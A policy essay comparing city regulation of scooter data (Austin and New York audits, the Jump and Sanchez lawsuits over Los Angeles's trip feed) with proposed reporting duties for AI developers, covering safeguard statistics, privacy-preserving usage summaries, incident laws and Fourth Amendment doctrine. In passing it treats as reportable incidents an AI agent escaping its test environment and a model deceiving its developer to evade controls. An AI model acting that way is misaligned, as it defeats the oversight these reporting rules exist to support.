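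The feed showed New York roughly where a scooter was, but the city needed inspectors to find out whether it was in anyone's way. They inspected 13,970 scooters in a year and found 24% of them badly parked, including 1,410 (about a tenth of all those inspected) that blocked the way for pedestrians.

Austin had a worse problem with its collision data. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *Electric Scooter Enforcement Program* (2024) examined two years of monthly collision reports from four operators. One operator reported 342 collisions, another reported 21, and the other two reported none. Even the smallest of the four had provided 166,665 trips. At the rate of clinic visits in Portland's first pilot, that many trips would have led to about 38 visits, so it is hard to believe that none of its riders crashed.

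The operators may have been reporting honestly. A company may not learn about a crash unless the rider reports it, and Austin's rules did not define "collision". City departments disagreed even about the number of deaths. The scooter staff knew of six since 2018, while the city's road safety staff estimated two or three a year, which would come to at least fourteen.

Austin's trip counts were more reliable, but the operators' monthly reports still did not match the city's public dashboard. The reports included bookings cancelled at the last minute, and the dashboard left them out. Since the city used the reports to charge 15 cents a trip, it may have collected fees for rides that never happened.

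Austin was slow to respond to bad parking even though staff could watch the scooters live through a contractor's software, so better data would not have fixed the problem. When a field worker found a badly parked scooter that was not an immediate danger, the worker filed a service request, the operator received an email, and the operator emailed back after dealing with it. Field staff spent about a tenth of their time on scooters and did not always check that someone had moved a reported scooter.

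The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Data for Environmentally Sustainable and Inclusive Urban Mobility* (2023) found that cities had been slow to use mobility data in their planning because they were short of staff, technology and money. It advised small cities to hire an outside firm. Transportation for America's *Shared Micromobility Playbook* (2025) warns that relying on outsiders can leave a city with less control over the data and a subscription it can't easily give up. Few cities planned for errors in the data, either. All twelve cities in a 2018 survey required trip data, but only two specifically addressed how to validate it.

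### Five layers of AI data

The developer of a hosted model already has much richer data than a scooter company, because every request passes through computers the developer owns or rents. A permit would have to specify which data the developer should send and how quickly. The table lists five suggested layers of data, each with a reporting delay that seems reasonable.

| Layer | Purpose | Delay | Likely error | Sensitivity |
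|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release notices and test results | Tell officials what a model can do before most people can use it | None: due before release | Tests that miss an ability | High for details of dangerous abilities, otherwise moderate |
| Use by type of task | Show what people do with the model and how that changes | A month | Conversations in the wrong category | Low, if every category is large |
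| Safeguard performance | Show how often blocks fail or stop harmless requests | A week, or an hour during an attack | Misuse that nobody detects, and false alarms | High, because attackers could learn what works |
| Incident reports | Warn officials about serious failures | One to three days | Incidents that the developer misses or decides not to count | High until the developer fixes the problem |
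| Individual conversations | Explain a particular incident | On request | Missing context, such as what the user did next | Very high |

Test results are the easiest to send, since developers produce them anyway. They are also the only layer that could stop a dangerous model before its public release. Their main weakness is that someone with a better prompt or better tools may later get the model to do much more than it did in the tests.

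Figures on how much people use a model for each task would help a regulator decide what to examine. If medical questions grew from 2% of conversations to 10%, for example, it would make sense to test the model's medical advice more thoroughly. Los Angeles wanted rapid reports because a scooter on a sidewalk can trip someone that afternoon. A shift in what people ask a chatbot usually takes weeks to matter, so a regulator wouldn't need these figures within five seconds, or even five days.

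Safeguard figures are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them involve serious misuse. The developer's screening software catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The software would flag about 900 harmful conversations and 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

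A regulator who knows the software's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

But the correction is very sensitive to small mistakes. If the software flags 0.11% of harmless conversations and the regulator believes it flags 0.1%, the formula gives about 12,000 cases of misuse instead of 1,000. The number of flags alone is therefore close to useless for measuring rare misuse. A developer should also report how many conversations were found to be harmful in a random sample of flagged conversations and in a sample of unflagged ones.

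Incident reports have the same problem as Austin's collision reports, so regulators should probably be more suspicious of a large developer that reports no incidents than of one that reports five.

Individual conversations are the AI equivalent of a rider's full route, but usually far more revealing, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Officials would rarely need these conversations except after an incident, and privacy law determines whether officials may demand them. A permit could require the developer to keep conversations related to an incident for a set time, so that they still exist if a court allows access.

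### Summarizing use without reading conversations

Developers can produce figures on use by task without staff reading the conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out names and other identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and another model names each group, for example "help with job applications". The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, checks the remaining names for private details, and shows staff only the groups and their sizes.

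Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That is good enough to detect common uses, such as programming if it accounts for a fifth of all conversations. But in a million conversations, an error rate of 6% would put 60,000 in the wrong group. If one in 600 of those errors landed in a group that really had 100 conversations, the group would appear twice its true size.

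OpenAI used a similar approach for a study of ChatGPT that it published with academic economists in September 2025. Automated classifiers sorted about a million conversations, and the researchers saw only the results. They compared the classifiers with human judgments on a public set of chats. The classifiers agreed well with the human judgments on whether a message was about work, less well on its topic, and poorly on whether the user seemed satisfied.

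Removing names and small groups makes it harder to identify someone but does not guarantee privacy. In 2025 Google researchers proposed Urania, a system that adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. In the simplest version, adding or removing a conversation can't make any result more than *e*^ε times as likely, where the developer chooses the number ε. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.11, so nobody could learn much from the result about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

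The guarantee comes from adding random noise. With ε = 0.1, a simple count would be off by about 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 40,000 but makes a count of 12 nearly useless. MDS uses a cruder method in its optional monthly reports, where operators hide any count of fewer than ten trips.

All of these methods protect people by hiding what is rare, and the worst misuse of AI is rare. A terrorist who asks for help with a virus is a group of one, so a system like Clio should leave that person out of its reports to a regulator. The summaries can therefore replace the other layers only for common harms. Catching severe misuse requires screening individual conversations. The developer can do this itself and report anything serious it finds.

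The summaries may not cover all use, because some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their conversations. The developer could summarize these conversations as they happen, if the contracts allow it, or at least tell the regulator what share of use is missing.

### What the law already requires

Existing and proposed laws cover the first and fourth layers fairly well. The table compares the main ones.

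| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Around release | Deadline for serious incidents | Regular reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published report on the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework | 72 hours | |
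| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Safety report to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Updates to the safety report |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Proposed, since revised | Published report on the model | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit for large developers |
| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Proposed | | | Monthly figures on computing power |

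The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws as closely related laws that the July FRONTIER Act would have displaced.

A short reporting deadline means little if the law defines incidents narrowly. SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model, or the theft of a model's weights, only if someone dies or is injured. The July FRONTIER Act covers both even when nobody is hurt. If an AI agent got out of its test environment and the developer shut it down an hour later, the developer would probably have to report it under the federal bill but not under SB 53. Both measures cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

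The broader definition seems better for a regulator that wants to learn, since near misses happen more often than disasters and can reveal the same faults. It would also produce more reports. The July bill says little about what a report should contain beyond the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It also does not let officials demand documents afterwards, so they might get only a vague report.

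The EU's code of practice sets a different reporting deadline for each type of harm. A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers get longer to report a death than a security breach, presumably because it takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death. All these deadlines depend on when the developer finds out or reaches a conclusion, so a company that investigates slowly can report later without missing them.

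None of the laws and bills in the table requires developers to regularly send officials figures on what customers do with their models or how often safeguards fail. The monthly reports in California's new bill come closest to a scooter feed in frequency, but they cover only computing power. A conditional deployment permit would need both kinds of figures, because a regulator can hardly decide whether to renew a permit after six months if it has only the launch report and no incidents have been reported.

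### Trade secrets and access

Industry groups object to sharing this much information. When Congress was considering the Great American AI Act in June 2026, Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice said the bill's audits and "data-sharing requirements" could endanger trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner.

The objection is stronger for AI than for scooters. A rival can find most of Lime's available scooters by opening Lime's app, but it can't see which of OpenAI's products are growing fastest or how OpenAI screens for dangerous requests. A leak could also hurt the public. A list of the prompts that most often get past a model's safeguards would be very useful to a criminal, and a government office that held such lists for every major developer would be an obvious target for spies.

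On the other side, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told the same newspaper that doing without independent auditors would be riskier than relying on them. Portland's experience with scooters offers some support for this view. The county had to check clinic records for the city to learn how many injuries the operators' reports had missed. Officials can't discover an error like that if they see only what a company decides to send.

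To satisfy both sides, the July FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets and security details from the reports they publish, but let the private auditors of the largest developers see unredacted records at any time. This seems sensible for the most sensitive layers. Auditors could also work on the developer's own computers and take away only totals, so there would be no government database of conversations to steal.

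Even with auditors, governments need capable officials. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without federal workers to enforce it, the June draft would be "just words on paper". A government that depends on auditors to understand AI would be in a similar position to a city that depends on a contractor's dashboard. New York at least hired Blue Systems itself, whereas AI developers would choose and pay their auditors.

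### A position and a judgment

The feed may report a scooter's location wrongly, but an inspector can go and measure the error, and the company and the city will generally agree on the answer. By contrast, whether a use of AI is harmful often depends on things that nobody can measure, such as whether a person looking for weaknesses in a hospital's network works for the hospital or plans to extort it.

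Even reviewers who read the whole conversation may disagree. A developer can also change its figures without changing its model. For example, its misuse rate will fall if it stops counting requests for lock-picking advice as harmful. When a regulator compares two developers, their rates might differ only because they define misuse differently.

Scooter data already showed signs of this problem. Cities could count vehicles and trips fairly well because equipment records these simple events automatically. Collision data was much worse because it depended on people reporting collisions and agreeing on what counted as one. Counts of tokens or users should therefore be about as reliable as trip counts, while figures on misuse will probably be closer in reliability to Austin's collision reports.

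The same distinction limits the rules a regulator could send back. A developer's software could easily apply a limit of 1,000 customers or a ban on connecting a model to payment systems. A rule against helping with cyberattacks is more like the helmet law, which a city can publish in a machine-readable format without making it easier to enforce.

A common definition of a harmful conversation would help. The regulator could write a few hundred example conversations, label each one harmful or harmless with reasons, and have every developer run its screening software on them. The results would show how strict each developer was, and the regulator could allow for this when comparing their reports. Developers could train their software to pass, so the regulator would have to change the examples often.

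The regulator could also copy the inspectors in Los Angeles who rented scooters to see whether their own trips appeared in the data. Its staff could open ordinary accounts, send 1,000 requests that a model's safeguards ought to flag, and look for them in the developer's next report. If 700 appeared, the developer would be catching about 70% of such requests, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The regulator needs this detection rate to work out how much misuse there is. Real criminals seem likely to disguise their requests better than the regulator's staff, in which case the 70% figure would be too high.

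## The scooter data lawsuits

Los Angeles could check the companies' reports closely because its permit required them to report every trip as it happened. Uber's subsidiary Jump objected to this rule from the start, and the dispute led to a lawsuit in March 2020. Scooter riders filed their own lawsuit that June, and it reached a federal appeals court.

### Jump holds back its trip data

In March 2019, Los Angeles gave one-year permits to eight operators, including Jump. LADOT (2020) counted an average of 12,800 vehicles on the street during that year. According to Jump's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2020), the company sent the city the locations, battery levels and repair status of its parked scooters and bikes, but held back the start, end and route of each trip for 24 hours.

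Jump said the one-day delay would prevent anyone from using the data to follow a rider who was still on the scooter, and would give the company at least a theoretical chance to challenge a particular demand before complying. The privacy benefit may have been smaller than it sounds. If the feed of parked vehicles kept the same ID number for each scooter, the city could see one disappear from a corner and reappear across town, and work out most of the trip from that.

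Uber officials freely admitted that the company had never fully complied with the permit, LAist reported. On 25 October 2019 the city suspended the permit and told Jump to remove its vehicles within 72 hours. Jump threatened to seek an emergency court order, and the city offered a hearing instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. suspends Uber's permit to rent out electric scooters and bikes* (2019), Uber called this an "eleventh-hour administrative review process" because the city had created it only that month. Jump's vehicles stayed on the street in the meantime.

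The hearing took two days, and in early 2020 the hearing officer, David Shapiro, upheld the suspension in a 13-page decision. Smart Cities Dive reported that Shapiro faulted Uber for offering no evidence that anyone had used the data to identify riders, and the city for not properly explaining how the data would help it solve problems. Jump complained that the decision ignored its arguments that the rule was illegal. The narrower question of whether Jump had broken its permit terms was easy to answer because the company admitted it had.

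Jump planned to appeal to the city's transport commissioners on 12 March 2020, but its permit was due to expire three days later and the pandemic was approaching, so the two sides called off the appeal. Jump agreed to send live trip data as a condition of a six-month extension, and the city agreed not to hold Jump's earlier refusal against the company. Jump agreed to share the data because its permit was about to expire, after more than four months of suspension and hearings had failed to persuade it.

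Jump had kept its right to sue, and it sued Los Angeles on 24 March. It argued that the trip records were its own business records, which the city could not demand without first giving the company a chance to object. It relied on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. Jump also said that the city had broken the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), which limits when government bodies can demand data from electronic devices. It further claimed that the city had let a private consultant write the data rules, although the consultant could profit if other cities adopted them.

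No judge ruled on any of these claims. Uber announced in June that it had withdrawn the lawsuit because Lime had taken over Jump in May, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Court dismisses lawsuit against micromobility data-sharing* (2021).

### What the riders claimed

On 8 June 2020 two riders, Justin Sanchez and Eric Alejo, sued the city. Their lawyers came from a private firm, two branches of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights. Alejo later dropped out of the appeal.

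EFF's *Complaint* (2020) conceded that MDS does not directly record who is riding. It argued that combining a trip's start, end and route with other information could still identify the rider and reveal a visit to a therapist, a marijuana dispensary or a Planned Parenthood clinic. An EFF lawyer quoted by the riders' law firm, Greenberg Glusker, said the protests taking place around the country that month made the privacy of people's movements more important. The riders asked the court to stop the city from collecting or keeping precise location data through MDS.

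Reading the complaint, the trial judge took the data to be accurate to within "a few dozen feet", while the appeals court reported an allegation of 1.11 centimetres. The smaller figure probably comes from the format used to record coordinates, since a ten-millionth of a degree of latitude is about 1.11 centimetres. A scooter's GPS is much less accurate than that. Clary, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Data Privacy and Urban Planning Experts*, supported Sanchez but put typical accuracy at about 40 feet, and much worse among tall buildings.

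### The 2021 dismissal

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. In most cases like this one, the government conducts a "search" if it intrudes on something a person expects to keep private and society considers that expectation reasonable. If there is no search, the amendment does not apply, however much data the government collects.

Judge Dolly Gee dismissed the riders' case in February 2021, before either side could demand evidence from the other. At that stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they would amount to a violation. In the *Order re Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2021), Gee accepted that somebody might identify the person who took a trip. But she reasoned that this would expose only that trip, because the data did not connect it to the rider's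 other trips.

Gee also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no Fourth Amendment privacy right in information they voluntarily give to a company. Riders know that a scooter company tracks its scooters, because it needs to do so to charge for the ride and show the next customer where the scooter is.

Gee also concluded that even if collecting the data was a search, it was a reasonable administrative search, meaning one that enforces regulations rather than investigating a crime. The riders agreed that any search would be administrative but disputed that it was reasonable. Courts judge reasonableness by weighing how private the information is and how intrusive the search is against how pressing the government's needs are and how well the search meets them. Gee thought the intrusion was minor and the city's interests substantial. The riders argued that the city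 had not explained why it needed such precise routes, but Gee found it "self-evident" that knowing where people ride and park would help the city write rules.

Like Jump, the riders cited *Patel* and argued that the city had to offer a chance to object before it took the data. Gee answered that *Patel* concerned searches in which officials could choose their targets, whereas MDS collected data on every ride. This reasoning has some merit, because an official cannot harass one person with a rule that applies to everyone. But it may also make it easier for a city to defend collecting everybody's data than a few people's, which does not address riders' concerns about mass surveillance.

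### The appeals court's reasoning

The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in nine western states. In May 2022 three judges unanimously upheld the dismissal, and in July they issued an amended opinion, *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*.

The city argued that Sanchez had no right to sue because he was complaining that somebody might one day analyse the data and identify him, which might never happen. The judges disagreed because Sanchez claimed that the collection itself violated his rights, and that injury was real enough to bring to court. Relying on the collection itself hurt his case later, because the data the city collected did not, on its own, name anybody.

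The judges then considered two lines of Supreme Court cases, one about tracking people's movements and the other about records held by companies. The table shows how the Court decided the main cases.

| Case | What the government obtained | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Miller* (1976) | A customer's bank records | No |
| *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) | The phone numbers a suspect dialled | No |
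| *United States v. Knotts* (1983) | A car's location on one journey, from a hidden beeper | No |
| *United States v. Jones* (2012) | A car's movements over 28 days, from a GPS tracker | Yes, because police had physically attached the tracker |
| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | A phone company's records of a suspect's location over 127 days | Yes |

The riders' strongest precedent was *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine even though the suspect's phone company already had the records. But the Court called its decision narrow and left *Smith* and *Miller* in place. The Ninth Circuit therefore asked whether the reasons for the doctrine applied to scooters, and decided that they did.

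The court first considered whether riders share their location voluntarily. A phone sends out its location whenever it is on, without its owner doing anything, but Sanchez chose to rent a scooter each time and knew the company would track it. Lyft had also told customers, in the privacy policy attached to his complaint, that it would share location data with the authorities when local law required it. The judges compared sharing location this way to telling a taxi driver where to go.

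The judges also thought that scooter data revealed much less than the phone records in *Carpenter*. Those records tracked one named man almost continuously for four months, and police could use similar records to look up anyone's movements over the past five years. Scooter data covered separate trips on vehicles that many people used. A regular rider might take one scooter to work on Friday, another to see friends on Saturday and a third home on Sunday. The judges thought this was more like the single car journey in *Knotts*.

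Finally, a city resident who objects to scooter tracking can walk, drive or take a bus instead. People could not realistically avoid phone tracking by giving up their cell phones, which the Supreme Court had called "indispensable to participation in modern society".

The point about voluntary sharing seems the strongest of these, at least under the law as it stood. The point about separate trips is weaker, because a commuter who makes the same journey every morning leaves a pattern even if the scooter is different each time. Some riders can do without scooters, but someone who works night shifts after the buses stop may not have much choice.

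### What the judges changed in July

The May opinion went further than it needed to. Hurwitz wrote that collecting anonymous traffic data did not become a search just because someone might later use it to work out where a person had been, quoting an earlier Supreme Court line that "an inference is not a search". A city could have cited that passage to defend identifying riders from data it already held.

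The judges removed the passage in July. In the amended opinion, they acknowledged that the Supreme Court has rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search", and said only that Sanchez had not alleged that anyone had actually used the data to identify a rider. They also added a warning that their decision was narrow and expressed no view on what would happen if the city shared the data with police or used it to work out who riders were or where they had been.

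Sanchez still lost, but because of the amendment, a rider with evidence that an official had looked up their trips could now argue that the question is open.

### Questions the courts did not answer

The appeals court found no search, so it said in a footnote that it did not need to decide whether a search would have been reasonable. Gee's view that the data rule was a reasonable administrative search therefore comes from one trial judge, and no other court has to follow it. A regulator who cites *Sanchez* to argue that administrative needs justify detailed data collection is relying on the trial court's reasoning, which the appeals court neither adopted nor rejected.

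*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*, a 2018 decision by another federal appeals court, suggests how that question might be argued. The court held that an Illinois city carried out a search when it recorded households' electricity use with smart meters, but found the search reasonable, partly because the city did not give the data to police without a warrant or court order. It warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often. Clary and colleagues argue that Gee should have let the riders find out how Los Angeles handled its data before deciding that the Los Angeles program was reasonable too.

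The CalECPA claim failed because Sanchez was not among those the act allows to enforce it. California's attorney general can sue a government body that breaks the act, and someone on trial can ask a judge to exclude evidence obtained in violation of it. A person targeted by a warrant or order can also challenge it in the court that issued it. Neither court therefore decided whether the city had broken the act. Uber had thought this claim was promising, and cited an opinion by the state legislature's lawyers in explaining its position to Fortune (2019).

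Police requests are another open question. The law firm ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022), which discusses the May opinion, says police might still need a warrant to make a company hand over one customer's past locations.

### How easily someone could identify a rider

The courts never tested the riders' factual claims, because the case ended before anyone gave evidence. The experts' brief argues that identifying riders is easy and cites several studies and news reports, some of which support that conclusion better than others.

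The best-known study, led by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and published in 2013, used 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. It found that four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of them, and that two were enough for more than half. The experts point out that two scooter trips provide four such points, since each trip has a start and an end.

But in the phone study, all the records from one phone carried the same code, so the researchers could measure how many points it took to tell one code from the others. MDS has no code for riders, so someone who knows about two of a person's trips can find those trips in the data but can't simply look up the rest. The 95% figure applies only if the person searching also has another database that links people's movements, such as location data sold by phone apps. Four scooter points might then pick out one phone,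 but most of the harm would come from the phone data, which also shows where the owner sleeps.

The same goes for the *New York Times* investigation that identified people, including a member of the Secret Service, from a huge set of phone locations. Researchers who identified soldiers from the fitness app Strava also used records that people had built up over time. These examples show that removing names does little to protect a long record of someone's movements, but a scooter trip usually lasts only a few minutes.

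The experts' argument about seeing someone ride is stronger. If each of the 12,800 vehicles in Los Angeles made two trips a day, about 18 trips would start each minute across roughly 470 square miles. Anyone who noticed when and where a neighbour set off, and who could search the database, would almost certainly find the trip and learn where the neighbour went. In New York, journalists similarly matched photographs of celebrities getting in and out of taxis to a public database of taxi trips.

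Regular trips are also easy to connect. If somebody rides from a detached house to the same office 20 times a month, the trips will cluster near one front door, and property or voting records may supply the rider's name. A location error of 40 feet might make the house next door a possible match, but not the whole street. Identifying the rider would be much harder in an apartment building with 200 residents.

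Morgan Herlocker, a specialist in mobility data, came closest to a direct test by combining real MDS data with public information. Herlocker found a midday trip from a high school in a conservative area to a block with a Planned Parenthood clinic. According to the experts, this identified a sensitive trip but not the student who took it. Classmates who noticed who was missing after lunch could probably have worked out who the student was.

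Gee had doubted that anyone would piece together all of one rider's trips, suggesting that it would take enormous time or resources. The experts reply that free mapping software can do much of this with a few lines of code. They are probably right if someone is determined to find one person's regular trips. Gee's doubt is more reasonable for occasional riders, or for someone trying to name everyone in the database.

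Police and lawyers had already used scooter records to find people. In Austin, Texas, security footage showed a bank robber escaping on a scooter. Police recognized the brand and used a subpoena to get the suspect's account details from the company, which would have had them even if the city had collected no data. In Chicago, according to the experts' brief, injury lawyers subpoenaed the city's own scooter database to solve a hit-and-run.

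The Chicago case is more troubling for a regulator because it shows that other people may try to get data that a city collected for planning. In an Illinois case that did not involve scooters, a stalker subpoenaed toll-road records to track his former wife despite a restraining order. A city that holds detailed trip records has to protect them from its own staff, hackers, police and parties to lawsuits. If it never collects them, it avoids these problems, although the company may still have the same records.

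### Whether the city needed so much detail

The city's best argument is that it could not trust companies to regulate themselves. If a company sends only totals, the city cannot check whether the company is keeping to its cap and serving poorer districts. The inspectors' test rides worked only because the city received records of individual trips. Live reports are also harder for a company to alter afterwards. The Open Mobility Foundation, which supported the city in the appeal, gave the court examples of public agencies using MDS to manage streets and plan infrastructure, according to the foundation's law firm, GMSR.

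The privacy groups' best argument is that most of these jobs could have been done with less data. Clary and colleagues say that most cities left trip data with the companies and queried it when necessary, often through a contractor that removed identifying details. They describe Los Angeles as the only city that required companies to send it everything directly. The table lists some of the city's aims and the data that would probably have been enough for each, based partly on the experts' suggestions.

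| Aim | Data that would probably be enough |
|---|---|
| Check that poorer districts get scooters | The number in each neighbourhood every two hours |
| Plan bike lanes | Routes grouped by street and time of day |
| Enforce a no-parking zone | A notice that a scooter has stopped inside the zone |
| Find scooters that block a sidewalk | An inspector or a photograph, because GPS is too inaccurate |
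| Check the companies' reports | Individual trips, which could arrive a day late |

GPS errors help the experts' case. Data with an error of 40 feet can be too imprecise for one of the city's main purposes but may still show that someone went to a particular clinic, which could embarrass the rider.

None of the aims in the table clearly requires the city to know within seconds that a trip has begun. Shapiro's criticism of the city therefore seems fair, even though Jump had plainly broken its permit. The case for individual trip records is stronger, because without them a city could hardly catch a company that invents its totals. A reasonable compromise would have given the city live locations for parked scooters and trip records a day late, which was close to what Jump was already sending. KTLA reported that Uber also offered grouped data almost immediately. However, this would have left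 the city with less to check.

### Privacy rules outside the courts

Gee had ended the order by suggesting that the breadth of the city's data collection might be a matter for public policy. The Los Angeles city council had already told LADOT, in November 2019, to explain within three months the specific purpose of each type of data it required through MDS. According to Greenberg Glusker, the department had not produced a detailed report by June 2020.

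In its own data protection principles, LADOT promised not to give police raw trip data unless the law required it, for example through a court order or subpoena. Gee declined to consider the content of the principles because the riders disputed whether the city followed them. The principles were also only a policy, which the department could revise.

The standard became somewhat more protective. In September 2020 the Open Mobility Foundation published a privacy guide that encouraged cities to treat MDS data as sensitive personal data, even though it contains no names. By March 2021 the foundation was testing a feature that told a city which zone a scooter was in without giving its exact location. A city could draw the zones to suit its rules, for example with small ones around no-parking areas and large ones everywhere else. This would reduce the risk to riders considerably, provided that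 cities used the feature and did not make every zone so small that it effectively revealed a scooter's exact location.

State legislators also considered the problem at a hearing in February 2020, where cities said they needed some trip data to enforce safety and equity rules and to plan infrastructure, but the legislators made no decision (Streetsblog California, 2020). AB 859, a bill introduced the next year, would have let public agencies require anonymized trip data and limited how they could share it, but it did not become law. Riders who worry about the data still have to rely mostly on the city's promises or on an attorney general willing to sue.

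## Privacy law applied to AI conversations and company records

Los Angeles won *Sanchez* because riders had chosen to share their location, a single trip revealed little about them, the data did not link a rider's trips to one another, and people could get around without scooters. A regulator defending a demand for AI data would want to make the same four points. At least two of those points have been weaker since June 2026.

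### What *Chatrie* left of the third-party doctrine

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left with $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them data on 19 people, without names. The police picked nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

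In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the government's argument that no search had taken place. The government said that two hours of data revealed little and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, the Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, pointed out that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. As for Chatrie's choice, Google had repeatedly pressed users to turn the service on without telling them how often it would record their location.

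Kagan's broader point, which matters more for AI, was that almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email, involves choosing to use some company's service. If that choice were enough to give up privacy, the government could read nearly all of it without a warrant. The majority held that people do not share information in a way that gives up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

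The Court left the third-party doctrine in place, and it still covers the bank records and dialled numbers of the 1970s cases. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, suggest that courts must now ask how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it because they wanted the company to have it. This is a reasonable reading, although the Court did not set out a formal test.

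The privacy law blog TeachPrivacy points out a weakness in this reasoning, since telephones and bank accounts were also indispensable when the Court refused to protect their records. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have applied the old doctrine because Chatrie had opted in. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Alito is probably right that the ruling will not help Chatrie, because the police relied on a warrant in good faith. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

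A rider who sued Los Angeles today would have a better case than Sanchez did. The Ninth Circuit relied on the rider's choice to rent each scooter and on *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, which Kagan has since limited to simple technology and public roads. The city could still answer that scooters mostly stay on public streets, that its records contain no names, and that it wanted to manage traffic rather than investigate a crime. *Sanchez* still binds trial courts in the western states unless the Ninth Circuit revisits it, but it would be weak support for a national data demand.

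### Totals and conversations

The four grounds give very different answers for a monthly total and for the text of a conversation.

The government has a decent argument that people voluntarily expose their chatbot conversations to the company. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants the company's system to read it and reply, while someone who stores a photo online doesn't particularly want the company to look at it. Fallon, a litigation lawyer, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. A search, like a prompt, is a question typed to a company's computer, so a court that followed *Kurtz* might treat the two the same way.

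But *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, and a user who asks software a question does not necessarily want other people to read it. Many users also go back to old conversations, as Google's users went back to Location History, which Kagan compared to a personal journal. The majority grouped Location History with emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. The ACLU of Massachusetts welcomes that passage but warns that it is not yet law, because the case did not require the Court to decide anything about emails.

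Whether users know about human reviewers may matter too. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users alleged in a proposed class action that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If developers tell users plainly that people may read their chats, the government can more easily argue that the users accepted that risk.

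The government's case is weaker for conversations than for scooter data on the next two grounds. Chats reveal far more than scooter routes, and an account can hold years of them under one name. A developer could send each chat separately and remove the account number, but the text may still mention the user's employer, street and sick child.

The last ground, whether people can do without the service, is less useful to the government after *Chatrie*. It had looked like the government's best one because most people managed without chatbots until 2022. In *Chatrie*, by the government's count, only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History. The majority opinion still protected it, partly because no court could say what share of users would make a service necessary.

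Reporting only totals avoids nearly all of this legal risk. If a developer reports that 40,000 people asked about back pain in March, nobody learns who they were. The risk returns if some groups are so small that officials could identify the people in them. Incident reports also carry little risk if they describe what the model did and leave out names and quotations. The Supreme Court has allowed far more revealing reports. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it rejected a challenge by banks to rules requiring them to report large cash transactions, including who made them.

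### The contents of messages

Courts have protected the contents of messages for much longer than they have protected location data. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the Supreme Court said officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail but may read the outside. A federal appeals court extended this rule to email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), after investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that the emails were protected even though the provider could read them.

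The *Warshak* court said, however, that a customer might lose this protection if the provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" messages. AI developers commonly tell users that they screen conversations for abuse, so the government could argue that this exception applies. The *Chatrie* majority's scepticism about opt-ins makes that argument less likely to succeed.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets a separate limit. Broadly, a company covered by the Act may not give the government the contents of customers' messages unless the government has a warrant or the customer consents. It also may not volunteer records about a particular customer to officials. The Act lists the legal process that lifts these bans, and a permit condition isn't on the list. Congress could add it, but a state could not.

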